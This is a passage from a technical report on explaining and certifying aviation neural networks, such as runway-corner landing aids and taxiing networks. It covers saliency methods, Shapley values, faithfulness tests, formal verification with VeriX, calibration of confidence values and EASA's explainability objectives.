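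Grad-CAM can also fail completely on runway corners, for a reason that doesn't arise in image classification. Some networks find a corner by giving every cell a score, converting the scores to weights *p*ⱼ that add up to one, and taking the weighted average position *u* = Σ*p*ⱼ*c*ⱼ, where *c*ⱼ is the position of cell *j*. Raising a cell's score moves the corner towards that cell. If each score is a weighted sum of the maps, with weights *v*ₖ, the gradient for map *k* in cell *j* is *v*ₖ*p*ⱼ(*c*ⱼ − *u*). These gradients add up to zero over all cells, so every αₖ is zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. The engineer can explain the score of the highest-scoring cell instead, but that shows why the network favoured the cell, not what determined the corner's exact position.

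A different approach is to replace the network, near one input, with a model simple enough to read. The best-known version is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs no access to the inside of the network. Given the network *f* and an image *x*₀, it looks for the simple model *h* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *h*, π) + Ω(*h*)

where *L* measures how badly *h* imitates *f*, π gives more weight to inputs close to *x*₀, and Ω penalises complexity. For an image, the engineer would:

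1. divide the image into patches of similar, connected pixels;
2. grey out random selections of patches and run the network on each altered image;
3. fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible, using at most *K* patches;
4. read off the coefficients, which estimate how much each patch raises or lowers the output.

The researchers who introduced LIME trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves, then used LIME to show that the classifier relied on snow in the background. An applicant could check in the same way whether a model relies on hangars. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on runway image data sets, cites a study that applied a variant called BE-LIME to object detection for visual landing.

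LIME's results depend on choices such as the size of the patches, the number of altered images and the definition of "close". If a patch contains both the threshold and the grass beside it, the certifier can't tell from the coefficient which of them mattered. Because the selection is random, two runs may also give different coefficients, so the applicant should repeat the analysis and report the spread.

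EASA also lists activation visualisation, which displays the maps that a single image produces inside the network. Cima and colleagues show this for a layer with 32 maps of 128 by 128 cells. It is most useful when an engineer compares an image the network handled well with a similar one it got wrong and looks for the first layer where their maps differ.

### A Shapley calculation for a climb-rate predictor

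For a system with a handful of named inputs, an applicant can use Shapley values, as the image methods are of little use there. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a total among the players who produced it. When they are used to explain a model, the players are the inputs and the total is the difference between one prediction and a baseline.

Suppose that a network predicts an aircraft's climb rate from its mass and the air temperature, and that the operator has shared the mass with the ground system. Without either value, the average prediction is 1,500 feet per minute. It falls to 1,300 with the mass known, to 1,450 with the temperature known, and to 1,200 with both known. How much of the drop of 300 is due to the mass depends on which input the engineer reveals first:

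| Order | Change due to mass | Change due to temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Mass first | 1,500 to 1,300: −200 | 1,300 to 1,200: −100 |
| Temperature first | 1,450 to 1,200: −250 | 1,500 to 1,450: −50 |
| Average | −225 | −75 |

The Shapley value is the average over all orders, here −225 for mass and −75 for temperature. The two add up to −300, the full change from the baseline. For *n* inputs, the general formula is

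φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that does not contain *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known.

Shapley values are attractive to an investigator because they always add up to the whole change in the prediction, but they don't show interactions between inputs. Separately, mass and temperature lower the prediction by 200 and 50, but together they lower it by 300. The extra 50 arises because the network predicts a larger loss from warm air for a heavy aircraft, and the method splits this amount equally between the two inputs. To check whether the network has learned this relationship correctly, an engineer needs the four original predictions as well as the two Shapley values.

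The engineer also has to choose a baseline. A network usually can't run with an input missing, so to represent an unknown mass, the engineer inserts masses from recorded flights and averages the predictions. Drawing these masses at random would give some small jets the mass of an airliner, and the network's predictions for such aircraft are meaningless. Drawing only from similar flights avoids this but produces different Shapley values. The applicant should document the choice under EXP-03, or two engineers may explain the same prediction differently.

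The number of combinations doubles with each additional input. Two inputs need four combinations, but twenty need 1,048,576, so a calculation over every pixel value is infeasible. Tools such as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations or group pixels into patches.

### Matching methods to the three goals

In the comparison below, a run is one pass of one input through the network. The figures for generative methods and LIME are typical orders of magnitude.

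| Method | Cost | Goal it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Filter visualisation | No runs | None directly, but it can reveal poor training |
| Maximally activating inputs | One run per image in the data set | Detection of residual bias |
| Generative methods | Hundreds of forward and backward runs per generated image | Search for unintended behaviours and residual bias |
| Gradient saliency | One forward and one backward run | Input-output link, for small changes |
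| Grad-CAM | One forward and one backward run | Detection of bias towards the surroundings |
| LIME | Around a thousand runs per output | Input-output link and residual bias |
| Shapley values | Up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with many runs | Input-output link and residual bias, for systems with few inputs |

Computing power will rarely limit explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators, because they all work on the ground, but their time is scarcer. If an applicant produces saliency maps for 10,000 test images and an expert spends thirty seconds on each, the review takes more than 80 hours. The applicant will have to review only a sample or measure the maps automatically, for instance by calculating what share of the saliency falls on the runway.

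A measurement of that kind would also give the certifier something to accept or reject. An applicant could commit in advance to showing that, on 95 per cent of test images, at least 80 per cent of the occlusion effect lies on the runway and a narrow strip around it. These numbers are illustrative, and EASA has set none. Without a threshold, an applicant can present almost any map as reassuring.

EASA's table of later changes to a model lists four kinds of change. Three of them make EXP-03, which covers explanation methods, applicable again, but only one does so for EXP-01 and EXP-02, which cover the people who need explanations. An applicant that retrains the landing aid on more runways can usually keep its list of stakeholders, but it will have to make new saliency maps.

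### What EASA and Daedalean concluded

Cima and colleagues tried most of the image methods on networks that detect aircraft, and were fairly sceptical of the results. They consider filter visualisation and generative methods useful sanity checks that may uncover faulty behaviour, but do not think these methods can guarantee correct behaviour. They also warn that engineers tend to see what they expect in a picture, and that some saliency maps reveal little about the model.

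Cima and colleagues give the example of a network that labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. The training data included the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a roughly triangular mast, similar in shape to a cone. Explanations should help engineers to trace this sort of fault. The resemblance is a plausible cause, but Cima and colleagues do not document that any method established it. They say only that comparing activations could have helped engineers to understand the error. An engineer could test the explanation by editing the mast out of helicopter images and checking whether the helicopter score falls.

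Cima and colleagues treat explainability methods as additional tests of whether the applicant has identified the operating conditions correctly. The applicant starts by assuming that the network uses the data in some way that doesn't match real operations, then gathers evidence against that assumption. In an old story from the field, a tank detector learned only the time of day because the photographs with and without tanks were taken at different hours. Cima and colleagues point out that requiring tanks to be equally common in the data at all hours would have prevented this. If nobody thought of the time of day, a saliency map gives the applicant another chance to catch the problem.

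Missed detections are harder to explain than false ones. If the traffic detector reports an aircraft, an engineer can check which pixels raised the score. If it misses one, there is no detection to trace back, and the miss may be more dangerous because it can lead to a collision. Cima and colleagues think activation displays and saliency maps can still help an engineer find out why the network missed the aircraft. For the landing aid, an applicant should analyse approaches where the network failed to find the runway as well as those where it misplaced the corners.

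The study also claims, more ambitiously, that learning assurance is itself a system-level explanation. On this view, the data, the development process and the statistical guarantees together explain why the model works, and do so better than anyone can explain a complex human decision. The argument has some merit, since authorities license pilots based on training and tests without understanding how their brains work. But an engineer can't use a guarantee that errors will be rare to work out what to correct after one occurs.

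### What the landing case left open

EASA's worked case on the landing aid covers development explainability only briefly. Under objective EXP-03, EASA describes the saliency analysis and what it can reveal, and refers to a 2022 FAA report for the details. The analysis also serves as evidence for the network's robustness. EASA does not say which stakeholder the saliency maps were meant for or which need they were meant to satisfy, and the case has no entry for objectives EXP-01 or EXP-02.

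Of the other explainability objectives, the case addresses EXP-09 on recording and three operational ones (EXP-11, EXP-17 and EXP-19) that a Level 1A system would not have to meet. EXP-17 concerns the validity of the explanation, but the answer oddly describes how the system estimates the uncertainty of its output. A good estimate helps the pilot decide how far to trust the corners, but it can't confirm that a saliency map is correct.

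Despite these gaps, EASA concludes that the applicant could fully meet all the explainability and learning assurance objectives, and therefore needs no extra layer of protection. It does say that the use cases are meant to test whether the objectives are practical, and need not be complete. An applicant can borrow the method from this case, but its few paragraphs are not a guide to how much evidence to provide.

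### Reading the features inside the network

Saliency methods show where in the image the important information is, but not what the network detects there. A bright patch over the runway threshold could mean that the network is responding to the markings, the edge of the tarmac, or the colour of the concrete in one simulator. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which by decomposing the network's activations.

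Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, applied this approach to a vision transformer that locates the four corners of a runway. The network divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 patches and represents each as a list of 384 numbers. The researchers kept the final step, which turns these lists into corner positions, to about 1,500 weights so that nearly all of the computation has to happen in the part they analyse.

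A single number in such a list rarely has a meaning of its own. The researchers assume instead that each list *z* is a sum of a few directions, or atoms, that do:

*z* ≈ *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + … + *x*₅₁₂*d*₅₁₂, with at most eight of the *x* values different from zero

The K-SVD algorithm finds the atoms *d* and the coefficients *x* together. With 512 atoms, the sums accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance in a held-out sample. The researchers displayed the image patches that activated selected atoms most strongly. This applied the maximally-activating-inputs method to directions instead of single activations. Some atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges or the horizon, and others to textures and rendering artefacts.

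Valentin and colleagues sorted all 512 atoms by comparing how often each was active across the four sources of their images, which included a flight simulator and satellite imagery. They classed an atom as "contentful" if it was active about equally often in all four, and as "stylistic" if its activity varied a lot. They then estimated how much the corner positions depend on each atom by multiplying its weight in the final step by its average strength. They report in the abstract that "almost all" of the weight falls on contentful atoms, but the measured share was 82 per cent, which leaves almost a fifth for stylistic atoms.

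This brings an applicant closer to meeting EXP-02 than a set of saliency maps would, because it gives one figure for the whole model and the certifier can look at the patches behind it. It is less clear whether the figure measures the right thing. A second network, which the researchers trained from scratch, scored 80 per cent, statistically the same as the first, but its median corner error on test images was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. The researchers acknowledge that the score can't explain this gap.

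The definition of "contentful" is a more serious problem for finding bias. If hangars stand beside many runways, they will appear in both the simulator and the satellite images. An atom that responds to hangars could then be active equally often in all four sources and count as contentful, and a network that uses the hangar to place the corners would get a good score. The method is better at detecting when a network depends on one simulator's colours than when it depends on the wrong object. A certifier would still have to look at the most influential atoms one by one, preferably all of them, since the published examples are slightly curated.

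The network is also not yet ready to be a product. The researchers note that an error of more than two pixels may make the estimated position wrong by hundreds of metres, and the better network's mean error was 4.4 pixels. All the images came from simulators or satellite imagery, not from a camera on an aircraft.

Valentin and colleagues link their work mainly to EASA's human-factors objectives on how a system represents its situation. They also use the atoms to detect images in which the network finds too little of the runway. For a Level 1A landing aid, however, EASA refers applicants to existing interface rules instead of those human-factors objectives. Such an applicant would more naturally offer the analysis under EXP-03, as an item-level method that EASA's list does not yet include. The applicant would have to plan for this early, because the features of a convolutional network, the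 type in Daedalean's landing aid, are harder to separate in this way. Valentin and colleagues chose a transformer partly for that reason.

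## Checking that an explanation is true to the neural network

An explanation is evidence only if it describes what the network computed. EASA covers this in objective EXP-17, under which the applicant should ensure "the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the end user's task. Validity is the only one of EASA's five proposed attributes for operational explanations that has no anticipated means of compliance in Issue 02.

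EXP-17 belongs to operational explainability, so it doesn't apply to a Level 1A landing aid. EASA sets no equivalent objective for the explanations that certifiers and investigators use. A certifier who doubts a saliency map would have to rely on EXP-03, which requires methods that satisfy the specified needs, and argue that a map that misrepresents the network satisfies none of them. The applicant should agree on this reading with the authority early, because faithfulness tests take time and some require access to the network's weights.

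In practice, the applicant has to validate the method that generates the explanations, using a sample that covers the ODD. The words "for each output" can't mean that somebody checks every explanation, because a conflict adviser may make and explain hundreds of proposals in a day.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers distinguish faithfulness, which is how true an explanation is to the network, from plausibility, which is how much sense it makes to a reader. A certifier can judge plausibility by looking at an explanation map, but judging faithfulness requires experiments on the network.

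Suppose an engineer explains the landing aid with a method that mostly highlights strong edges in the image, though nobody knows this. On a typical approach, the strongest edges are the runway's borders and threshold markings, so the map highlights the runway, and the certifier sees the features a pilot would use. But the map would look the same if the network used the hangar next to the runway to locate the corners. The certifier would then approve a biased network because the map matched expectations.

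An engineer who prefers tidy maps may also wrongly reject a method whose maps are faithful. If a network relies on the texture of the grass, for example, a faithful map looks messy. Applicants should therefore choose a method by its test results, before they see its maps for the final network.

Even a saliency map that marks the right region can explain very little. In a 2019 paper against explaining black boxes, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog that look almost identical, although one is meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute".

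### Randomising the weights

The standard faithfulness tests are several years old, and most come from general image recognition rather than aviation. The best known is from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. The engineer:

1. makes a saliency map with the trained network;
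2. replaces the weights of the last layer with random numbers and makes the map again;
3. does the same with the layer before it, and continues until the whole network is random;
4. measures how similar each new map is to the original, for example by correlating the ranks of the pixels.

In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, so it could only memorise the images, and compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

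Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed these tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This variant of gradient saliency discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. It produces unusually crisp pictures, but the crispness comes largely from the input image. The pictures hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized, so they could not have been explaining what those layers had learned.

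For the landing aid, an engineer could run the randomisation test on a hundred images in an afternoon. The test would also show the problem with Grad-CAM on runway corners, because a map that is blank for the trained network stays blank when the weights are random.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is faithful, however. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that a map of random noise passes easily because it changes every time it is generated. They also found that randomising the upper layers tends to leave the strongest activations from the lower layers in place, so even a faithful map may change only partly. A certifier can use the test to reject a method but needs other evidence to accept one.

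### Deleting what the map highlights

A deletion test checks the map against the network's output. For the landing aid, the engineer greys out the 5 per cent of pixels ranked highest on the map, runs the network again and records how far the predicted corners move. The engineer then repeats this in steps, greying out more pixels each time. If the map is faithful, the corners should move much further than when the engineer greys out the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

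Random pixels are too easy a comparison for runway images, though. An edge detector uses no information about the network, yet deleting the pixels it marks would remove the runway's outline and probably move the predicted corners a long way. The applicant should show that the saliency map does better than the edge detector. Otherwise, the map may contain no information about this network.

As with occlusion, the corners may move because of the grey patches rather than the missing information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by deleting the highlighted pixels from the training images too and retraining the network. If the deleted pixels had mattered, the new network should perform badly. Several popular methods, including plain gradients and guided backpropagation, did no better than a random choice of pixels. Images are also so redundant that a network retrained after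 90 per cent of the pixels were deleted at random still classified about 64 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 77 per cent for the original.

Retraining is a good way to compare explanation methods, but it produces a different network from the one the applicant wants to certify. Realistic edits to the input are more useful for a frozen network. An engineer can cover a hangar in the image with grass copied from beside it, or render the same landing approach in a simulator with and without the hangar.

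The reverse experiment keeps the highlighted region and replaces everything else. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, tried this on Anchors, a method related to LIME that selects parts of an image meant to be almost sufficient for the prediction. They overlaid the explanations for 100 handwritten digits and 100 traffic signs on other images from the same data set. With ten other images, the prediction stayed the same for 85 of the digits and 72 of the signs. With a thousand, it stayed the same for only 37 digits and 15 signs. In one case, they placed the region highlighted for a "keep right" sign on a new background, and the network classified it as "yield" with 99.92 per cent confidence.

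This would worry an investigator, who might conclude from such an explanation that the rest of the image did not contribute to an error. The test is harsh, since a traffic sign pasted onto another sign is not a realistic scene. Still, a claim that part of an image is sufficient should hold when the background changes.

### When methods disagree

An applicant could also run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had met conflicting explanations in their work. They then compared six methods on four data sets of tables, text and images. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners had no principled way to choose between them.

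One of their measures is the share of the *k* most important inputs that two methods have in common. Suppose the conflict adviser uses twenty named inputs, and LIME and SHAP each list the five that matter most to a proposed left turn. If three inputs appear in both lists, the agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. If the methods differ on whether one of those three, closing speed, counts for or against the turn, the agreement on both name and direction is only 2/5, or 0.4.

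A low agreement figure doesn't prove that either method is wrong, because the two may measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a small change in closing speed, while a Shapley value compares the actual speed with a baseline. Both methods can also be wrong despite a high figure. For example, LIME and SHAP both grey out patches when they explain images, so the same artificial inputs could distort both explanations.

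The disagreement between methods matters most when applicants present their evidence, because an applicant with six methods to choose from can show the certifier whichever map looks best. To prevent this, the EXP-03 documentation should state in advance which method counts and how the applicant will report conflicting results from the others.

### A mathematical limit

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that tuning cannot make some attribution methods reliable for certain questions. Their results apply to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A complete method gives attributions that add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Linearity means, roughly, that the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. For flexible models such as neural networks, these methods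 can be no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves when an input changes.

A climb-rate predictor with a single input shows why. Suppose that the network receives only the air temperature, that its average prediction is 1,500 feet per minute and that it predicts 1,450 at 20 degrees. Completeness then allows only one attribution:

*φ* = 1,450 − 1,500 = −50

The attribution of −50 depends only on the prediction at 20 degrees and the average. It would be the same whether the network's curve was falling, rising or flat at 20 degrees. The certifier therefore can't use it to tell whether the network has learned that climb performance declines with temperature. A reader would probably still conclude from it that warm air lowers the prediction and that another degree would lower it further.

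The −50 still correctly describes how this prediction differs from the average, and it misleads only readers who use it to answer a different question. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which give the exact slope at 20 degrees but no information about 30 degrees.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the climb rate, the engineer runs the network at 19, 20 and 21 degrees, and for the landing aid, on images with and without the hangar. These experiments look more like tests than explanations, but they provide direct evidence of how the input affects the output, and the certifier doesn't have to trust an attribution method.

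### What VeriX proves about a taxiing network

Engineers can try only a limited number of changes to an image, but formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to cover every change up to a given size. Wu and colleagues built their VeriX system on a formal verifier, and their examples include an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi.

A camera on an aircraft's right wing photographs the taxiway. Software crops the picture and reduces it to 27 by 54 grey pixels, and a neural network uses these to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The images come from TaxiNet, a research prototype. Wu and colleagues used them to train their own network, which had two hidden layers of only 20 and 10 neurons. Its mean error was 0.82 metres.

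For an image *x*, VeriX divides the pixels into an explanation *A* and a set *B* of irrelevant pixels. The engineer chooses ε, the largest change allowed in any pixel, and δ, the largest acceptable change in the output. VeriX then guarantees that

|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ

for every image *x*′ that matches *x* exactly on *A* and differs by at most ε in each pixel of *B*. It builds the two sets as follows:

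1. Rank the pixels from least to most influential, by changing each one and observing the output.
2. Take the next pixel and ask the verifier whether any combination of changes to it and to the pixels already in *B* could shift the output by more than δ.
3. If the verifier proves that none can, add the pixel to *B*.
4. If not, add it to *A* and save any image the verifier found in which the output does shift too far.
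5. Repeat until every pixel is in *A* or *B*.

The saved images are useful in themselves, because each gives the engineer a concrete input that causes an unacceptable error.

With ε at 5 per cent, the explanations mostly followed the centreline and a more distant line. They also included the bottom middle of the picture, even when there was no line there. Wu and colleagues think the network has to take into account the centreline's absence there. Someone who judged explanations by plausibility might have dismissed this area as noise.

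This is a much stronger result than a saliency map, but it is easy to overstate. Wu and colleagues suggest that a 5 per cent margin covers modest changes in brightness, for instance from the weather, but their guarantee applies only when the pixels in *A* stay fixed, and a change in the light would affect those too. The margin is also far too small to cover a new object, since replacing grass with a hangar changes many pixels by much more than 5 per cent.

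An investigator can't conclude that the network ignored the pixels VeriX calls "irrelevant". Suppose that the output shifts too far only if pixels 1 and 2 both change. If VeriX checks pixel 1 first, it finds that changing this pixel alone is harmless and puts it in *B*. Pixel 2 then has to go into *A*. If it checks pixel 2 first, pixel 2 is irrelevant and pixel 1 is the explanation. Both explanations satisfy the guarantee, but each leaves out a pixel that the network uses.

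### The cost of a proof

Wu and colleagues measured the computing time on three other networks for the taxiing task, with ε at 3 per cent:

| Hidden layers | Average time per check | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 neurons | 0.02 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Two layers of 30 neurons | 0.09 seconds | 387 seconds |
| Two convolutional layers with 4 filters each, then 20 neurons | 2.6 seconds | 8,815 seconds |

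Explaining the convolutional network's output for one picture of 1,458 pixels took almost two and a half hours. The landing aid's images have 262,144 pixels, about 180 times as many, so one explanation would take around eighteen days even if each check took no longer. The checks would take longer, because the landing aid's network is larger and the worst-case time for an exact check grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

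One way to apply VeriX to larger networks is to use an incomplete verifier, which can return "unknown" for a pixel. VeriX then adds that pixel to the explanation, so the guarantee still holds, but the explanation may be larger than necessary. On handwritten digits, the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 of the 784 pixels. Wu and colleagues used this approach to explain a traffic-sign network with more than 100,000 neurons, which took about two and a half hours per small image.

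*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes VeriX+, a faster version of VeriX. It checks pixels in batches, so a single proof can exclude a whole batch from the explanation. It also checks them in a better order, using mathematical bounds on how much each pixel can change the output. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the average time fell from 439 to 42 seconds. For one on traffic signs, it fell from 1,898 to 251 seconds, and the explanation shrank from 569 to 356 pixels.

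In 2025, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues proposed replacing the large network with a much smaller one, built so that any explanation proved for the small network also holds for the large one. Such methods make formal explanations more feasible for bigger models, but an applicant can't yet count on getting one for a full-size camera image.

The applicant's choices during training can make a network's answers easier to explain. In the VeriX+ experiments, explaining a correct answer took 128 pixels on average for a network trained to resist deliberately disturbed images, compared with 177 for an ordinary one. The first network was slightly less accurate, at 92.9 per cent instead of 93.8. When the ordinary network was wrong, its explanations averaged 399 pixels. An investigator might therefore look more closely at an answer with an unusually large explanation, although averages are weak evidence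 about a single case.

### Judging the methods against the three goals

EASA's three minimum goals under EXP-02 need different kinds of evidence:

| Goal | Best available evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the input-output link | Direct changes to the input; saliency methods that pass the randomisation and deletion tests; VeriX for small networks | Applies only near the images examined |
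| Detect residual bias | Realistic edits of a suspected object, across many images | Somebody has to suspect the object first |
| Support the absence of unintended behaviours | A search for counterexamples, alongside testing | Finding none does not prove there are none |

The methods work best for checking the link between inputs and outputs. An applicant can measure how far a corner moves when the threshold markings fade, and repeat this across the ODD. For a system with a few named inputs, such as the climb-rate predictor, engineers can cover the ODD quite densely.

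Saliency maps are more useful for finding possible sources of residual bias than for confirming them. If a map highlights a hangar, the engineer edits hangars out of a few hundred images and measures the effect. If the predicted corners don't move, the map was probably misleading. This approach is sensible because the map doesn't have to be fully faithful, as long as it is good enough to pick out the hangar.

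Explanations of sampled outputs can't show that a network has no unintended behaviour, however many of them look right. If a fault affects a proportion *p* of images, the probability that it appears in none of *n* random images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bring this below 5 per cent, the applicant needs about 3/*p* images. For a fault that affects one image in 100,000, that means 300,000 explanations, which would take an expert 2,500 hours to review at thirty seconds each.

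Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that every map is faithful, that the expert recognises the fault and that the sample matches real operations. If the landing aid goes wrong when a low sun shines on a wet runway, and nobody collected such images, a larger sample from the same data won't reveal the fault. A formal proof for each image won't reveal it either, because each proof covers only tiny changes to its image, so inputs that differ more from the collected images remain unchecked.

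### Whether certification needs explanations

Some researchers doubt that applicants should explain opaque networks, and Rudin argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead. She points out that if an explanation agreed with the network on every input, it would be equivalent to the network, and nobody would need the network itself. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and its reader can't tell which ones. She also disputes that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly when the inputs are structured and meaningful.

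Rudin's argument is convincing for the conflict adviser. Its inputs include distances, speeds and headings, so an applicant could try to rank the solutions with a short scoring table. If the table performs nearly as well as the network, a certifier could reasonably ask why the applicant needs the network. Camera images are harder, because a single pixel has no meaning and a table over 786,432 numbers would be unreadable. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, but the comparison still takes place in opaque layers. The landing aid adopts part of her approach by using the network to locate the runway's corners and conventional software to do the rest.

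However, she sets a high standard for explanations. To show that a network depends on hangars, an engineer needs a reliable answer to only that question, not a complete account of the network.

Others would rely on testing and assurance. Cima and colleagues allowed for this when they set out to find which gaps in learning assurance explainability could fill, "if any". *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes one such test, an automated search in a flight simulator for situations in which the original TaxiNet prototype failed at the taxiing task. The researchers diagnosed several failures and retrained the network, which raised the share of runs that met the specification from 55 to 86 per cent. They called the remaining 14 per cent "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system.

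Testing measures what ultimately matters, whether the aircraft stays near the centreline. Its main weakness is that a network can pass for the wrong reason, for instance by relying on a hangar that stands beside every simulated runway. A saliency map may then lead the engineer to a test that nobody had thought of. This is the strongest argument for requiring explanations of vision networks, and it supports using explanations during development more than presenting them as proof at the end.

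EASA takes a middle position by requiring explanations in addition to learning assurance. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA says the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". The same principle could apply to EXP-17. If the safety case doesn't depend on the saliency maps, a randomisation test and a deletion test may be enough. If the applicant relies on the maps to argue that the network is unbiased, the certifier should also ask for edited images, comparisons with other methods and limits set in advance.

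The FAA puts more weight on assurance. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and warns against treating AI as if it were a person. The roadmap is a plan rather than a set of requirements, and contains nothing as detailed as EASA's nineteen objectives. The FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace also suggests this emphasis, since it had no separate item on explainability, but it covered only a function of low criticality.

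### Where a means of compliance could come from

EASA does not specify which tools and processes applicants should use to meet its objectives, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes its own processes for the trustworthiness analysis and AI assurance. This freedom is useful while research is moving quickly, but two applicants could meet EXP-17 with evidence of very different strength.

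In Issue 02, EASA says that it will use research, certification projects and industry standards to complete the anticipated means of compliance. The main research project it names, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), is unlikely to settle how to comply with EXP-17. According to EASA's summary, MLEAP dealt with generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. These subjects support learning assurance, but they do not include the validity of explanations.

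A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE was still writing the industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, when EASA published Issue 02. It is a process standard that covers the steps developers carry out and document. Documenting an explanation method would satisfy EXP-03 more readily than EXP-17, which requires a test of the method and a result that would count as failure. Outside aviation, the technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers the evaluation of explainability. An applicant could use it to structure a proposal, but would still have to agree with the authority on the tests and thresholds for its own network.

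## Stating how confident the model is in an output

An explanation of a network's output can be faithful even when the output is wrong. EASA has separate objectives for confidence in the output. Under EXP-04, the applicant should design the system so it can deliver "an indication of the level of confidence" in the AI/ML constituent's output. Under EXP-07, the system should also be able to monitor whether that confidence is within specified limits.

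The applicant can base the indication of confidence on actual measurements or on a quantified uncertainty. For the landing aid, the measurement could be a comparison with satellite navigation. If the camera puts the aircraft 12 metres left of the centreline and the satellite receiver puts it 3 metres left, at least one is wrong by several metres. But a pilot benefits most from the camera when there is no second source to compare it with. A quantified uncertainty comes from the network or from its errors on test images, so the system can provide it on every approach.

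A frozen network gives the same output each time it receives the same image, so engineers learn nothing about its confidence by running it again. Cima and colleagues suggest comparing successive camera frames, adding a little noise to the image or running several networks. Engineers can also train the network to output its own uncertainty.

EASA gives no anticipated means of compliance for EXP-04. For EXP-07, the anticipated means is that the system should compute a level of confidence in its outputs, which largely repeats EXP-04. The applicant has to propose the limit, the method and the evidence that the value is correct.

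### Whether a confidence value explains anything

Although both are development objectives, the end user may also receive the confidence value, because EASA wants explanations to include it "as needed". The operational objectives also cover training and procedures for low-confidence outputs.

A confidence value alone explains very little. "Runway found, 93 per cent" does not show how the network found the runway, which EASA's definition of explainability requires. The value does help a reader judge whether to act on an output. For example, a controller has a reason to check a proposed turn more carefully if it is marked 60 per cent than if it is marked 99 per cent.

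An investigator can use the recorded confidence value to sort failures. If confidence was low when the landing aid misplaced the corners, the investigator should ask why the display kept showing guidance. If it was high, the confidence estimate failed along with the network, and the investigator needs output-level methods to find out why. Either use depends on the confidence value being accurate.

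### Calibration

A confidence value is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right. Cima and colleagues write this as

P(correct prediction | predicted confidence = *p*) = *p*

If the model is well calibrated, about 30 per cent of outputs with 70 per cent confidence should be wrong when measured over many outputs. EASA calls calibration important for surrogate models, which replace slower physics calculations, but does not mention it in EXP-04 or EXP-07.

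The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer groups the outputs by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and weights the gaps by group size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where group *b* contains *n*ᵦ of the *N* outputs. Suppose that a runway detector produces 1,000 outputs:

| Average confidence | Outputs | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
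|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 80% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 points |
| 95% | 700 | 630 | 90% | 5 points | 3.5 points |

The ECE is 6 percentage points. Under EXP-07, the applicant might set the limit at 90 per cent, so that the system rejects the 300 outputs in the first two rows. That would remove 105 of the 175 errors, but also 195 correct outputs. One in ten of the remaining outputs would be wrong, twice the rate that the stated confidence implies.

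If wrong outputs tend to have lower confidence values than correct ones, the applicant can choose a workable limit by counting errors on test images, even if the values aren't calibrated. Calibration matters once someone reads a value as a probability or a safety engineer uses it in a calculation.

A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence values are uninformative. A detector that assigned 82.5 per cent confidence to each of the outputs above would have an ECE of zero, because it is right 82.5 per cent of the time, but nobody could use that confidence to tell a good output from a bad one. Researchers therefore also measure sharpness, which is how narrow or decisive the stated uncertainties are.

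Averaging over the whole ODD can also hide poor calibration in particular conditions. Suppose the detector gives 90 per cent confidence for 500 midday images and 500 images with a low sun, and is right on 98 per cent of the first set and 82 per cent of the second. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but a pilot landing into a low sun faces an error rate of 18 per cent, almost twice the 10 per cent implied by the detector's confidence.

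### Why a softmax score is not a probability

Networks that choose between categories usually end with a softmax function, which converts raw scores *v* into positive numbers that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ)

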